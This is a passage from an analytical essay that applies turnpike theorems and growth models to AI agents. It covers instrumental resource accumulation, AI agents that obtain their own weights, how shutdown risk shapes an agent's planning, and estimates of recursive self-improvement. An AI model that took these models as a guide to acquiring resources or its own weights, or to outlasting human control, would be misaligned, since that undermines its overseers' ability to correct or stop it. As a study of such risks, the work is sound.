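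When planners discount the future, thresholds can exist even with a convex technology. Deissenberg, Feichtinger and colleagues, in *History Dependence and Global Dynamics in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, show that the starting point can determine the long-run outcome even in strictly concave models. This can happen when a planner values wealth for its own sake as well as for the consumption it buys. But in the ordinary one-good model with smooth curves, convexity rules out a threshold with extinction below it and unlimited growth above it. Kamihigashi and Roy (2003), in *A Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Model of Optimal Growth*, explain that under convexity an extra unit of stock never becomes more productive as the total grows, so if growth is worthwhile at very large stocks, it is also worthwhile at small ones. Without convexity, the same planner might drive a small stock to extinction but grow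 a large one without limit.

### How patience restores the turnpike

The threshold in the worked example requires impatience as well as increasing returns. In Radner's proof, every period away from the turnpike reduces the final result by the same percentage, so the losses accumulate without limit. In the example, a planner that stays at zero instead of at a stock of 10 forgoes a gain of 3.5 each period, but with a discount factor of 0.9, all these gains together are worth only 35 today. Because this total loss is limited, it cannot rule out staying away from the turnpike for ever.

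Kamihigashi and Roy show that enough patience usually restores the turnpike. They prove a neighbourhood turnpike result, in which the long-run stock from a given starting stock approaches the golden rule stock as the discount factor approaches one. The golden rule stock is the smallest stock that allows the highest constant consumption. In the worked example, this stock is 10, which allows consumption of 5 units a period.

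Suppose the planner can either stay where it is and consume 4 units a period, or reach the golden rule stock in 20 periods and consume 5 units a period from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay multiplies the value of the 5 units by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which makes them worth 4.09. Moving is therefore better even if the planner consumes nothing on the way. A longer journey requires more patience, but some discount factor below one is always high enough.

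This argument does not assume convexity or smoothness. Kamihigashi and Roy note that economists normally associate turnpike results with concavity, but their linear model has essentially no concavity. Output must increase with the stock, but the curve may bend either way and may jump upwards. The worked example meets this condition if output keeps rising, even very slightly, as the stock grows beyond 10.

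The most important condition for this result is that every stock up to the golden rule level can sustain itself with something to spare, so that the planner can reach that level. If stocks below 3 shrank by 5 per cent a period, a planner with 2 units could never reach 10, however patient it was. Akao and colleagues find the same limit in Dechert and Nishimura's model, where greater patience lowers the threshold only as far as the smallest stock that can sustain itself.

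The linear model also requires a single golden rule stock and a ceiling on growth, but the model with concave utility does not. Kamihigashi and Roy find that the result can fail in the concave model only if four conditions all hold: the golden rule stock is finite, the planner starts above it, the planner cannot reduce its stock to that level in one step, and several stocks tie for the highest constant consumption. They argue that this combination is fragile because a small change in the technology breaks the tie.

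"Close to one" can still be a demanding requirement, because how patient the planner must be may depend on the starting stock. Thresholds can exist even when planners discount only a little, and *Skiba points for small discount rates* gives a method for locating them.

Radner's planner is as patient as possible, since it gains nothing by consuming early. With the technology in the worked example, it would build up its stock from any positive starting level. Only a minimum stock set by the technology, such as the 3 in the modified example, could prevent this.

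All these models contain a single good, so they show how much planners accumulate but not which mix of goods they hold. Kamihigashi and Roy think an extension to several goods is possible, but they do not prove one.

### Two turnpikes from one technology

Two goods can produce increasing returns of a different kind. In the two-good example used to explain the proof, production needed both goods, and an even mix grew fastest. Suppose instead that total output is

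y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.1 × √(x₁² + x₂²).

Doubling both stocks still doubles output, so the technology has constant returns to overall scale. But combining the goods now reduces output. One unit of either good alone yields 1.1 units, while half a unit of each yields only 0.78. Two incompatible kinds of computing equipment might behave like this if a mixed fleet needed twice as many engineers and spare parts. The example assumes that the planner cannot run the two goods as separate operations. If it could, every mix would grow by a factor of 1.1, and the technology would be convex again.

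The prices (1, 1) still work as support prices. The square root of x₁² + x₂² is never more than x₁ + x₂, and the two are equal only if one of the stocks is zero. Value therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.1, and it reaches that limit only when the stock is all good 1 or all good 2, so the economy has two turnpikes.

The value-loss argument still limits the time a planner spends away from both extremes. At any mix between 90:10 and 10:90, the growth factor of value is at most 0.906 times its maximum. A planner who starts with one unit of each good and wants good 1 can therefore spend at most six periods in that range, however long the horizon. The argument does not determine which extreme the planner chooses, because there is no value loss at either.

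If the planner can divide output freely between the goods, the choice of turnpike makes no difference, because it can grow along either one and take its last output in whichever goods it wants. Two planners with the same final goal might therefore hold completely different stocks for the whole horizon, and two with different goals might hold the same stocks.

The choice of turnpike matters if converting one good into the other loses some of it. Suppose output comes in the same proportions as the inputs, and converting a unit of one good yields only half a unit of the other. A planner wants paperclips, and at the end it can make one from each unit of either good. It starts with nine units of good 1 and one of good 2. Converting the unit of good 2 leaves 9.5 units of good 1, which then grow by a factor of 1.1 each period. Converting to good 2 instead would leave only 5.5 units to grow at the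 same rate, so the planner chooses good 1. If it had started with one unit of good 1 and nine of good 2, it would have chosen good 2.

A planner who wants staples, and can make them on the same terms, does the same thing as the paperclip planner. What these planners do depends on their starting mix of goods, regardless of which product they want in the end. Some starting mixes lead to one path and some to another, and Deissenberg and colleagues call the boundary between them a Skiba curve when there are two stocks. Here the boundary is the line where the planner has equal amounts of both goods. Deissenberg and colleagues connect this kind of history dependence with Brian Arthur's work on new technologies, in which increasing returns make the outcome very sensitive to starting conditions.

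The final goal matters again if planners want the goods themselves. With nine units of good 1 and one of good 2, a planner who wants good 2 has to accept the conversion loss at some point. If it converts at the start, it ends with 5.5 × 1.1ᵀ units after T periods. If it grows along the good 1 turnpike and converts at the end, it gets 4.75 × 1.1ᵀ. It therefore converts at once, while a planner who wants good 1 stays with good 1, so their stocks differ from the first period to the last.

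Increasing returns to overall scale do not lead planners to different mixes in this way. Suppose that stocks x₁ and x₂ form an effective stock of 2√(x₁x₂), which produces output through the threshold technology in the worked example, and that output can be divided freely. Ten units split evenly give an effective stock of 10 and yield 15. Split 80:20, they give an effective stock of 8 and yield 8.4. The even mix gives the largest effective stock for any amount invested, so all planners prefer it, though they may still disagree about whether to invest.

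### Which of the four claims survive

A planner accumulates first only if it is above the threshold or patient enough not to have one. An impatient planner below the threshold spends its stock on its goal immediately.

The claim that different goals lead to the same mix still holds under increasing returns to overall scale, at least among planners who accumulate. It fails when each good has its own increasing returns and planners want the goods themselves. If they instead want something that either good can produce equally well, planners who start with the same unequal amounts of the two goods still choose the same mix when converting one good into the other is costly.

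The starting point matters again in both situations. It can determine whether the planner accumulates when there is a threshold, and what it accumulates when there are two turnpikes and converting assets from one to the other uses up resources. The clearest loss is that predicting what a particular agent will do may now require knowing what it owns.

With two turnpikes, the limit on exceptions is weaker because it applies only to time spent away from both, not to time spent away from one chosen in advance. An impatient planner below a threshold never comes near the turnpike, so its exceptions never end.

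### Whether AI agents face such returns

Training a model is a fixed cost. A developer can then copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for almost nothing, and each copy needs only hardware and electricity to run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to running models for users. A developer with a similar split but twice as many users could spread its research and development spending over twice as much work.

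The Chinese developer DeepSeek published more detailed figures. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the training of its V3 model at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports that serving V3 and a related model to users cost $87,072 a day at the same price. At that rate, about 64 days of service cost as much as the training run. This fixed cost would be large for a small operator but was modest for a service of DeepSeek's size.

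This advantage is bounded. Suppose an agent must spend F on training in every period to stay competitive, and the rest of its stock then grows by a factor of 1.5. A stock of x grows by a factor of 1.5 × (1 − F/x), which is 0.75 at 2F, 1 at 3F, 1.35 at 10F and 1.485 at 100F, and never reaches 1.5. An agent with less than 3F shrinks however patient it is, but returns are nearly constant for large agents, as the turnpike theorem assumes.

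Running a model efficiently can also require a minimum scale. DeepSeek's V3 has many specialized parts, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each piece of text. To keep all the experts in use, DeepSeek spread the text-generating stage over units of 18 servers with eight chips each. V3 can run on much less hardware, but less efficiently, so such a minimum slows a small agent's growth but doesn't stop it.

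These costs matter less to an agent that already has a trained model. DeepSeek released V3's weights publicly, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it. An agent that obtained its own weights would be in a similar position. It would face the full fixed cost only if it needed to train a successor, and the threshold would then depend on how soon it needed one.

The risk of shutdown can make an agent impatient even if its goal does not favour earlier results. An agent that expects a 10 per cent chance of shutdown in every period, and cares only about what it achieves before then, plans as if its discount factor were 0.9. With the technology in the worked example and a stock of 2, it would spend everything on its goal at once. If the chance of shutdown fell to 4 per cent, the same agent would save and build. Reliable human control could therefore keep an agent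 with few resources from accumulating more, but it would not stop an agent that already had a stock of 10. An agent that cared about the world after its own shutdown, and expected others to continue its work, would not discount for this reason.

Specialization is the most likely source of several turnpikes. Chips, software and trained models work best when they fit one another, so an agent that starts with one family of equipment may need fewer resources to expand that family than to switch. Two agents could then hold incompatible hardware indefinitely. The loose form of instrumental convergence would still hold, because both would need large amounts of electricity, metal and manufacturing capacity. It would be weakened only if one agent sought resources that people also need and the other sought resources that people can easily spare.

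## Technology that changes in foreseen ways

In Radner's theorem the turnpike is a fixed mix of stocks, because the same processes are available in every period. In practice, technology changes, often for reasons that no planner controls. Keeler (1971), in *A Twisted Turnpike Theorem*, gives the examples of weather, conflict, and technical progress that is faster in some sectors than in others. Planners with different final goals can still follow a common path if they foresee such changes. The mix of stocks along this path, which Keeler called a twisted turnpike, shifts over time.

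### A best mix that drifts

The two-good economy used to explain the proof gave both goods equal weight in production. Suppose instead that good 1 has the weight w and good 2 the weight 1 − w:

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.2 × x₁ʷ × x₂¹⁻ʷ.

At w = 0.5 this is the old formula. The technology is convex and has constant returns at every w between zero and one, and the planner can still divide output freely between the goods. One per cent more of good 1 raises output by about w per cent, and one per cent more of good 2 raises it by about 1 − w per cent. A stock therefore grows fastest when good 1 makes up a share w of it.

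Now let w rise by 0.01 a period from 0.5 to 0.8, and let every planner know this in advance.

| w, which is also the best share of good 1 | Growth factor at the best mix | Growth factor at 50:50 | Growth factor at 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

A planner who wants only good 1 and a planner who wants only good 2 both hold half of their stock in good 1 at the start, 65 per cent midway and 80 per cent at the end. Only their last outputs differ, as in the original economy. A planner who ignored the drift and kept half of the stock in each good would finish the 30 periods with about a seventh as much as the others.

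### Comparing optimal paths with each other

Radner's proof measures how far a path is from one fixed mix. When the technology changes, there may be no such mix, but a proof can instead compare two optimal paths with each other. McKenzie did this in a model that varies over time but has no uncertainty.

Suppose planners A and B start with the same stock and get the same utility from consumption along the way, but want different things at the end. In a given period they hold the stocks k_A and k_B, and their plans have the support prices p_A and p_B. At A's prices no production plan beats A's own, so adopting B's plan for that period would bring A a loss or at best no gain. The same is true of B and A's plan. When we add the two losses, the utility terms cancel, because both planners face the same technology and the same utility in that period. The sum equals the change over the period in

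D = (p_A − p_B) · (k_A − k_B).

D starts at zero because the stocks start equal, and it never falls. Suppose that every period in which the paths are more than ε apart adds at least v to D, and that limits on final stocks and prices keep D from ending above M. Then A and B are more than ε apart in at most M/v periods, however long the horizon. This holds even if the technology changes from period to period, as long as the same minimum loss v applies in every period.

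In *A Twisted Turnpike*, Keeler (1970) proved a result of this kind for a closed economy in which each process makes a single good. He studied efficient paths, on which a planner could end with more of one good only by ending with less of another. Under his assumptions about the technology, the support prices of different efficient paths become nearly the same over a long horizon.

His longer study, Keeler (1969), *Projective Metrics and Economic Growth Models*, used a measure of distance that compares only proportions. Such a measure suits changing technology. Suppose each period's technology shrinks the distance between any two sets of price ratios by at least 30 per cent. Ten different technologies in a row then shrink it by more than 97 per cent, so the two sets approach each other even though neither becomes constant.

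Similar prices do not guarantee similar stocks. If two inputs are almost perfect substitutes, a tiny difference in price can move a planner from one to the other. Keeler therefore also assumed that substitution becomes harder as a planner relies more on one input, and that this effect does not fade over time. Long efficient paths then lie close to each other most of the time. His assumption that each process makes only one good excludes von Neumann's treatment of durable equipment, where a used machine counts as a second product.

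Keeler added that the common path is hard to compute. When technology is constant, one set of inequalities gives the best mix for all periods, but when it changes, the best stocks today may depend on processes that will exist many periods from now.

Maliar, Maliar and colleagues (2020), in *A tractable framework for analyzing a class of nonstationary Markov models*, use the turnpike property to get round this difficulty. They assume the economy stops changing in some distant period, solve for that period, and work backwards to the present. They then check that a different ending would leave the early periods almost unchanged. In their simplest example, a planner with an infinite horizon invests 35.6 per cent of output. A planner with no use for capital after the last period invests nothing in that period, but still invests 35.3 per cent four periods earlier.

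The method fails when the distant future still affects the present. Maliar and colleagues give the example of a monetary policy model in which a future event affects today's economy no matter how far off it is.

### How the technology may change

Suppose that the two goods gradually become better substitutes, so that a period at 80:20 reduces growth by 20 per cent at first, then by 10 per cent, then by 5 per cent, halving each time. A planner who stays at 80:20 forever loses only about 35 per cent in total. Radner's chain can no longer limit the number of periods spent away from the turnpike, because its comparison path may lose more than that.

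A change that affects only one goal can make planners differ more. Suppose a planner wants paperclips, which keep indefinitely, but the process that makes them will disappear after period 50. The planner grows along the turnpike for 49 periods and turns all its output into paperclips in the 50th. A planner who wants staples, and can make them at any time, keeps accumulating until the end. Over a horizon of 100 periods, the two differ for about half the time, and each period added to the horizon is another in which they differ. The proof fails because its comparison path, which makes paperclips at the end, is no longer feasible.

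In a 2019 article in Economics and Business Review, Panek excludes this case by assuming that a process, once available, stays available. Under several further conditions, he proves that the number of periods away from the turnpike has an upper bound that does not depend on the horizon. One condition is that the growth factor approaches a ceiling quickly. This condition holds if the gap to the ceiling halves every period, but not if the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of periods so far.

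Panek has also proved a stronger result about paths that have already reached the turnpike. They stay within a distance ε of it until the last period if prices do not rise and do not fall too far. Over the remaining periods, falling prices must reduce the value of the turnpike's stock by a smaller share in total than would be lost in a single period spent beyond ε. With the value losses of the original two-good economy, the limit would be 20 per cent to rule out departures beyond 80:20, but only half a per cent to rule out departures beyond 55:45.

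This theorem also requires some fixed mix to remain best throughout, so it does not cover the drifting economy above. The best mix changes there even though prices stay constant, with a unit of either good always worth the same. Planners with different goals still converge in that economy, so Panek's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In separate work on the twisted turnpike, Panek finds that a path that reaches this turnpike stays near it, except perhaps at the very end, if prices do not change too abruptly.

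Other theorems by Panek assume that the technology approaches a limit. *A Non-stationary Gale Economy with Limit Technology, Multilane Turnpike and General Form* (Panek, 2019) covers planners who care about more than the final stocks. But in a 2023 paper in *Economics and Business Review*, in which investment drives the change in technology, Panek concedes that the existence of such a limit is open to doubt or at least hard to verify.

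*Turnpike Theorems in Nonconvex Nonstationary Environments* (Joshi, 1997) extends turnpike theory to an economy whose technology is random, nonconvex and changing over time. The proof uses the monotonicity of optimal plans, which means that a planner who starts with more does not fall behind one who starts with less, together with a quantity whose expected value never rises from one period to the next. Constant technology is a special case of changing technology, so impatient planners can still face thresholds under increasing returns, and a full turnpike result needs conditions that exclude them.

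In *The Stochastic Turnpike Property without Uniformity in Convex Aggregate Growth Models*, Joshi drops the requirement of a minimum loss that is the same at all times and in all states of the environment. Both models contain a single good, so they can help show whether the starting point matters, but not which mix of goods planners hold.

In *Sensitivity of optimal paths with respect to horizon length*, Maćkowiak studies how optimal paths converge as the horizon changes. His result allows several goods and does not need convexity, but it requires the final stock to be sustainable.

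### Shared forecasts

Every planner in the drifting economy knew w. McKenzie's model also has no uncertainty, and the planner in Maliar and colleagues' model knows the whole future sequence of technology parameters, but not the random shocks. Results that seem to come from the turnpike theorem alone depend partly on these assumptions.

Suppose w will be 0.65 next period, but one agent expects 0.5 and another expects 0.8. Even if they have the same final goal, the first holds 50 per cent of its stocks in good 1 and the second holds 80 per cent. Their growth factors are about 4.5 and 6 per cent below the best possible. A third agent that expects 0.5 but wants the opposite good at the end holds the same mix as the first. To predict these mixes, an observer would need to know the agents' beliefs but not their goals.

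Experience may remove such disagreements. If agents see each period's w and can rearrange their stocks every period, an agent that simply expects the last value to continue misjudges w by only 0.01 and loses about 0.02 or 0.03 per cent of growth. But if it has to fix its mix ten periods in advance, the same rule leads it to misjudge w by 0.1 and lose 2 per cent or more in every period. Agents can then disagree for a long time without ignoring any evidence, because the evidence about the relevant period has not yet arrived. If the errors persist, the losses compound, and the number of periods that agents spend at different mixes can grow with the horizon.

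Agents with identical forecasts can still choose different mixes. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8 in each period, independently of the past, and agents must choose their mix before learning its value. An agent that maximizes the average amount it will end with holds about two-thirds of its stock in good 1. One that maximizes the worst possible result holds half, because an even mix grows by a factor of 1.10 whichever value w takes, and every other mix grows more slowly if w is 0.5. These agents might want the same good and rank all certain outcomes in the same way, but their attitudes to risk differ. Those attitudes are part of their final goals, so under uncertainty the goal can affect the mix from the first period.

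### AI agents whose inputs change within months

A new chip or a new way of training models can change which mix of processors, memory and electricity is most useful. This matters more the further the best mix moves in the time an agent needs to change its stocks. An agent that can reassign its processors within a week needs little foresight, even if the best use for them changes every few months. An agent planning a data centre to open in two years has to guess what equipment will be worth putting in it.

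Agents should therefore agree most about inputs that they can rearrange quickly and inputs whose usefulness hardly depends on the next design. Electricity probably belongs to the second group, since every kind of computing equipment needs it. They are more likely to disagree about specialized equipment that takes a long time to build.

Copies of one AI model would probably make similar forecasts, even if their users gave them different goals. Models from different developers might too, if they learned from much the same text. Such agents could all hold the same mix and all be wrong. Similar behaviour among them would then be evidence of shared beliefs, but only weak evidence that their mix best serves many goals.

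Differences in forecasts weaken the claim that accumulation comes first much less. The agents who expected 0.5 and 0.8 both reinvest everything until the end, and both want large amounts of each good, which is all that the loose form of instrumental convergence requires. An agent stops accumulating early if it foresees the loss of a process that its goal depends on. Starting proportions still lose their influence among agents who share a forecast and can rearrange their stocks. The claims about a common mix and a bounded number of exceptions now require that agents agree about the future and that departures from the common path still leave an agent worse off.

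A common path that is hard to compute is also hard for people to predict. If technology were constant, an observer who knew the available processes could work out the mix that any patient agent would hold. When technology changes, the observer also needs forecasts at least as good as the agent's, and a very capable agent may foresee changes that people do not. Watching other agents could help the observer predict the mix, because agents with the same forecasts would hold similar mixes even if their goals differed.

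## Technology that the agents improve themselves

The planners in the drifting economy could foresee new technology but not create it. An AI agent can spend resources on research, which makes knowledge another stock that it accumulates. Economists call this endogenous technical change. Unlike machines and grain, an idea only has to be produced once and can then be used at any scale.

### Why there may be no fastest steady path

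Suppose an agent has *k* machines and designs of quality *a*. Each machine yields *a* units of output, so total output is *k* × *a*. The agent can turn each unit of output into one new machine or one unit of design quality, and old machines and designs are worthless after one period.

With 4 machines and designs of quality 4, the agent produces 16 units, which it can split into 8 of each. These yield 64 units, or 32 of each, which then yield 1,024. The agent's stocks grow by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16. In general, if the agent has s units of each, its stocks grow by a factor of s/2.

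This economy has no von Neumann path, because that path must have the largest growth factor α, and here the growth factor s/2 exceeds any α once the stocks are large enough. It has no support prices either. At any prices, a stock that goes from 8 of each to 32 of each quadruples in value, and a larger stock gains proportionally more. Radner's chain of inequalities requires a limit on how much value can grow in each period, and this economy has none. Under bounded increasing returns, by contrast, the advantage of size eventually runs out.

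Research does not always eliminate the steady path. It does in the first version because doubling the machines alone doubles output, and better designs raise it further. If output were instead 2.2 × √(ka), this would be the two-good economy used to explain the proof, with designs as the second good, and the turnpike would be half machines and half designs.

*Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2013) studies an economy that can have a turnpike even though research keeps improving its technology. Researchers find new ideas by combining old ones in pairs. The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas, so knowledge would grow faster than exponentially if combining ideas took no resources. But turning a promising pair into useful knowledge takes physical resources, and output has constant returns to capital and knowledge together.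 A sufficiently patient planner with enough capital reaches the turnpike in finite time and follows it towards steady growth. If the planner starts with less than a threshold amount of capital, which depends on its initial knowledge, research eventually stops and the economy stagnates.

### Growth without limit in a finite time

In continuous time, unlimited increasing returns can have a stranger result. Suppose a stock x grows according to

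dx/dt = 0.1 · x^1.5.

Its growth rate is 0.1 × √x, which is 10 per cent a year at a stock of 1 and 100 per cent at a stock of 100. From a starting stock x₀, the solution is

x(t) = 1 / (1/√x₀ − 0.05t)².

The stock becomes infinite when the expression in brackets reaches zero. This happens at year 20 for a stock that starts at 1, and at year 14.1 for a stock that starts at 2. Under constant returns, with dx/dt = 0.1 · x, neither stock ever becomes infinite, and the larger stock remains twice the size of the smaller.

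| Year | Stock from a start of 1 | Stock from a start of 2 | Lead | Lead under constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 23 | 5.8 | 2 |
| 13 | 8.2 | 307 | 38 | 2 |
| 14 | 11 | 19,800 | 1,780 | 2 |

A lead that widens like this gives developers a reason to race. The turnpike theorem does not apply to this case, because it is about long horizons and this equation has no solution beyond year 20.

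### What physical limits change

No real stock becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then. The effect on the lead depends on whether the limit is on the stock's growth rate or its size.

Suppose no agent's stock can grow at a rate above 100 per cent a year, because equipment takes time to build and install. The richer agent reaches that limit in year 12.1 and the poorer one in year 18. In year 18 the richer agent has about 350 times as much as the poorer one, and this ratio stays the same because both now grow at the same rate. If instead growth can accelerate without limit but each agent has room for only a million units, the richer agent fills its space just after year 14 and the poorer one just before year 20. From then on they have equal stocks.

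Ideas can also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as efficient. Improving one part of a process may also do little for the whole. If two steps of training each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, training still needs about half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that later stall.

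If the agent eventually finds every useful idea, technology stops changing and Radner's theorem can apply again, with a higher α than before. The years of rapid research then count as exceptions near the start of a long horizon, and their number does not depend on the horizon's length.

### The returns to research

Researchers who study this feedback in AI use a parameter called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, where efficiency is how much AI capability or work a given amount of compute produces.

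A common model gives the speed at which efficiency A improves as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ,

where R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The exponent λ is at most one, and it falls below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r = λ/(1 − φ).

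Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ). Growth accelerates if φ + λ is above one, which is the same condition as r being above one. With no duplication of work, the results are:

| r | Time each doubling takes, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
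|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings would take 3.4 years in total. If r is near one, a small error in estimating it can therefore change a forecast from a slowdown to an explosion.

This threshold applies to software alone. If the agent also builds more chips, and twice as many chips do twice as much work, any lasting improvement in software makes the stock of chips grow faster. The equation with the exponent 1.5 describes software on fixed hardware when r is 2, but also an agent that reinvests in hardware when r is only 0.5. An accumulating agent could therefore have no steady path, even if r is well below one, until it runs short of sites, energy or something else it cannot multiply.

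### Estimates for AI software

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency to triple each year, and they assume that research effort does too, because estimates of staff growth range from two- to threefold a year and chips have grown about 3.3-fold. These figures make r equal to 1, which is the threshold. But the estimates they review for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples, r would range from about 0.4 to 2.1.

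*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its ranges also extend from below one to above one, and it describes the underlying measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) draws the bolder conclusion that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

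In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined r with an estimate of how far software is from its limits. They gave a probability of about 60 per cent that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. These percentages are best read as careful guesses. One reader of their post on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would hide this.

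Even an r above one is not enough if AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace the whole feedback loop, in which research raises efficiency, efficiency raises capability, and capability raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, progress would accelerate without growth in staff or compute if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent.

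Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI after a rise of about 16 points, or 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50 per cent, but the required increase is roughly 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

### Whether compute is a bottleneck

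More AI researchers may achieve little if they have too few chips for their experiments. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. If σ is 0.5, and the two inputs start out equal in quantity and importance, even an infinite supply of researchers would only double research effort, because the fixed amount of compute would still limit how many ideas they could test.

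Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware depends on σ. If σ is above one, the condition is again that r exceeds one. If σ is below one, φ must exceed one, which would mean that human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. They find that fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the laboratories used more of it per employee. Taken alone, this pattern gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour are good substitutes. But models also grew, and an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive. When they counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the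 estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in their model, and they treat the result as indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu cannot tell from their data which version is right. For lack of better figures, they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could make their second estimate badly wrong.

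Eth and Davidson considered two obstacles, the months needed to train a model and the cost of experiments. They answered that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms enlarge the best model that a laboratory can train by the same proportion, so the laboratory can run no more experiments at that scale than before. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI systems were better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, progress would be less limited by the number of large experiments a laboratory can run.

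Training may also have a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. If better algorithms need ever more compute to be useful, progress on fixed hardware would stall. But laboratories may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more compute, in which case a laboratory with a fixed supply might look for different ones.

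People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency produces more AI research per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks complement each other in this model, so abundant AI labour cannot simply replace missing human work. The model does not include limits on compute for training and experiments.

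### Reports from the laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at a record, though OpenAI's compute had grown too. These figures mostly measure the effort that goes into research. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

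Evidence about the pace of progress is mixed. The evaluation organization METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with some uncertainty, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

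In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if improvements are becoming harder to find, because AI may then have to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its old pace.

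AI agents seem to do best at research when people have set the target. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety with a fixed scoring method, and the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak baseline and the best achievable result. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains.

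AI is therefore already speeding up AI research in at least one leading laboratory, but this does not show that r is above one. A large increase in research effort can double the pace of research once, even when returns are diminishing. If the pace kept rising while staff and compute stayed constant, that would be evidence of self-sustaining growth, but no laboratory has held them constant.

### Research that serves only one goal

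Better chips, cheaper energy and better research methods help an agent that wants paperclips as much as one that wants staples. But the first agent can also study how to make paperclips, and that research is useless to the second. How long the two agents behave alike depends on when they have to begin research specific to their own goals.

Suppose stocks grow by 10 per cent a year, the horizon is 100 years, and a design that doubles the final number of paperclips takes 100 units to develop. Using those units in year 50 reduces the final stock by about 11,700 units, because they would have grown for 50 more years, while using them in year 99 reduces it by only 110. An agent that can develop the design quickly will therefore wait until almost the end of the horizon.

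If the research cannot be done in less than ten years, the agent has to start ten years before the end. It then differs from the staple agent for ten years instead of one, however long the horizon is, so the bound on exceptions still holds. General research can shorten the delay. Suppose a project needs ten years of work at today's speed, and general research doubles that speed every five years. After 50 years, the agent could finish the project in under four days. General research does not help when the delay comes from waiting, for example when the agent must observe a slow natural process or see how a treatment affects people over decades. An agent that is unsure how long its research will take also has a reason to start earlier.

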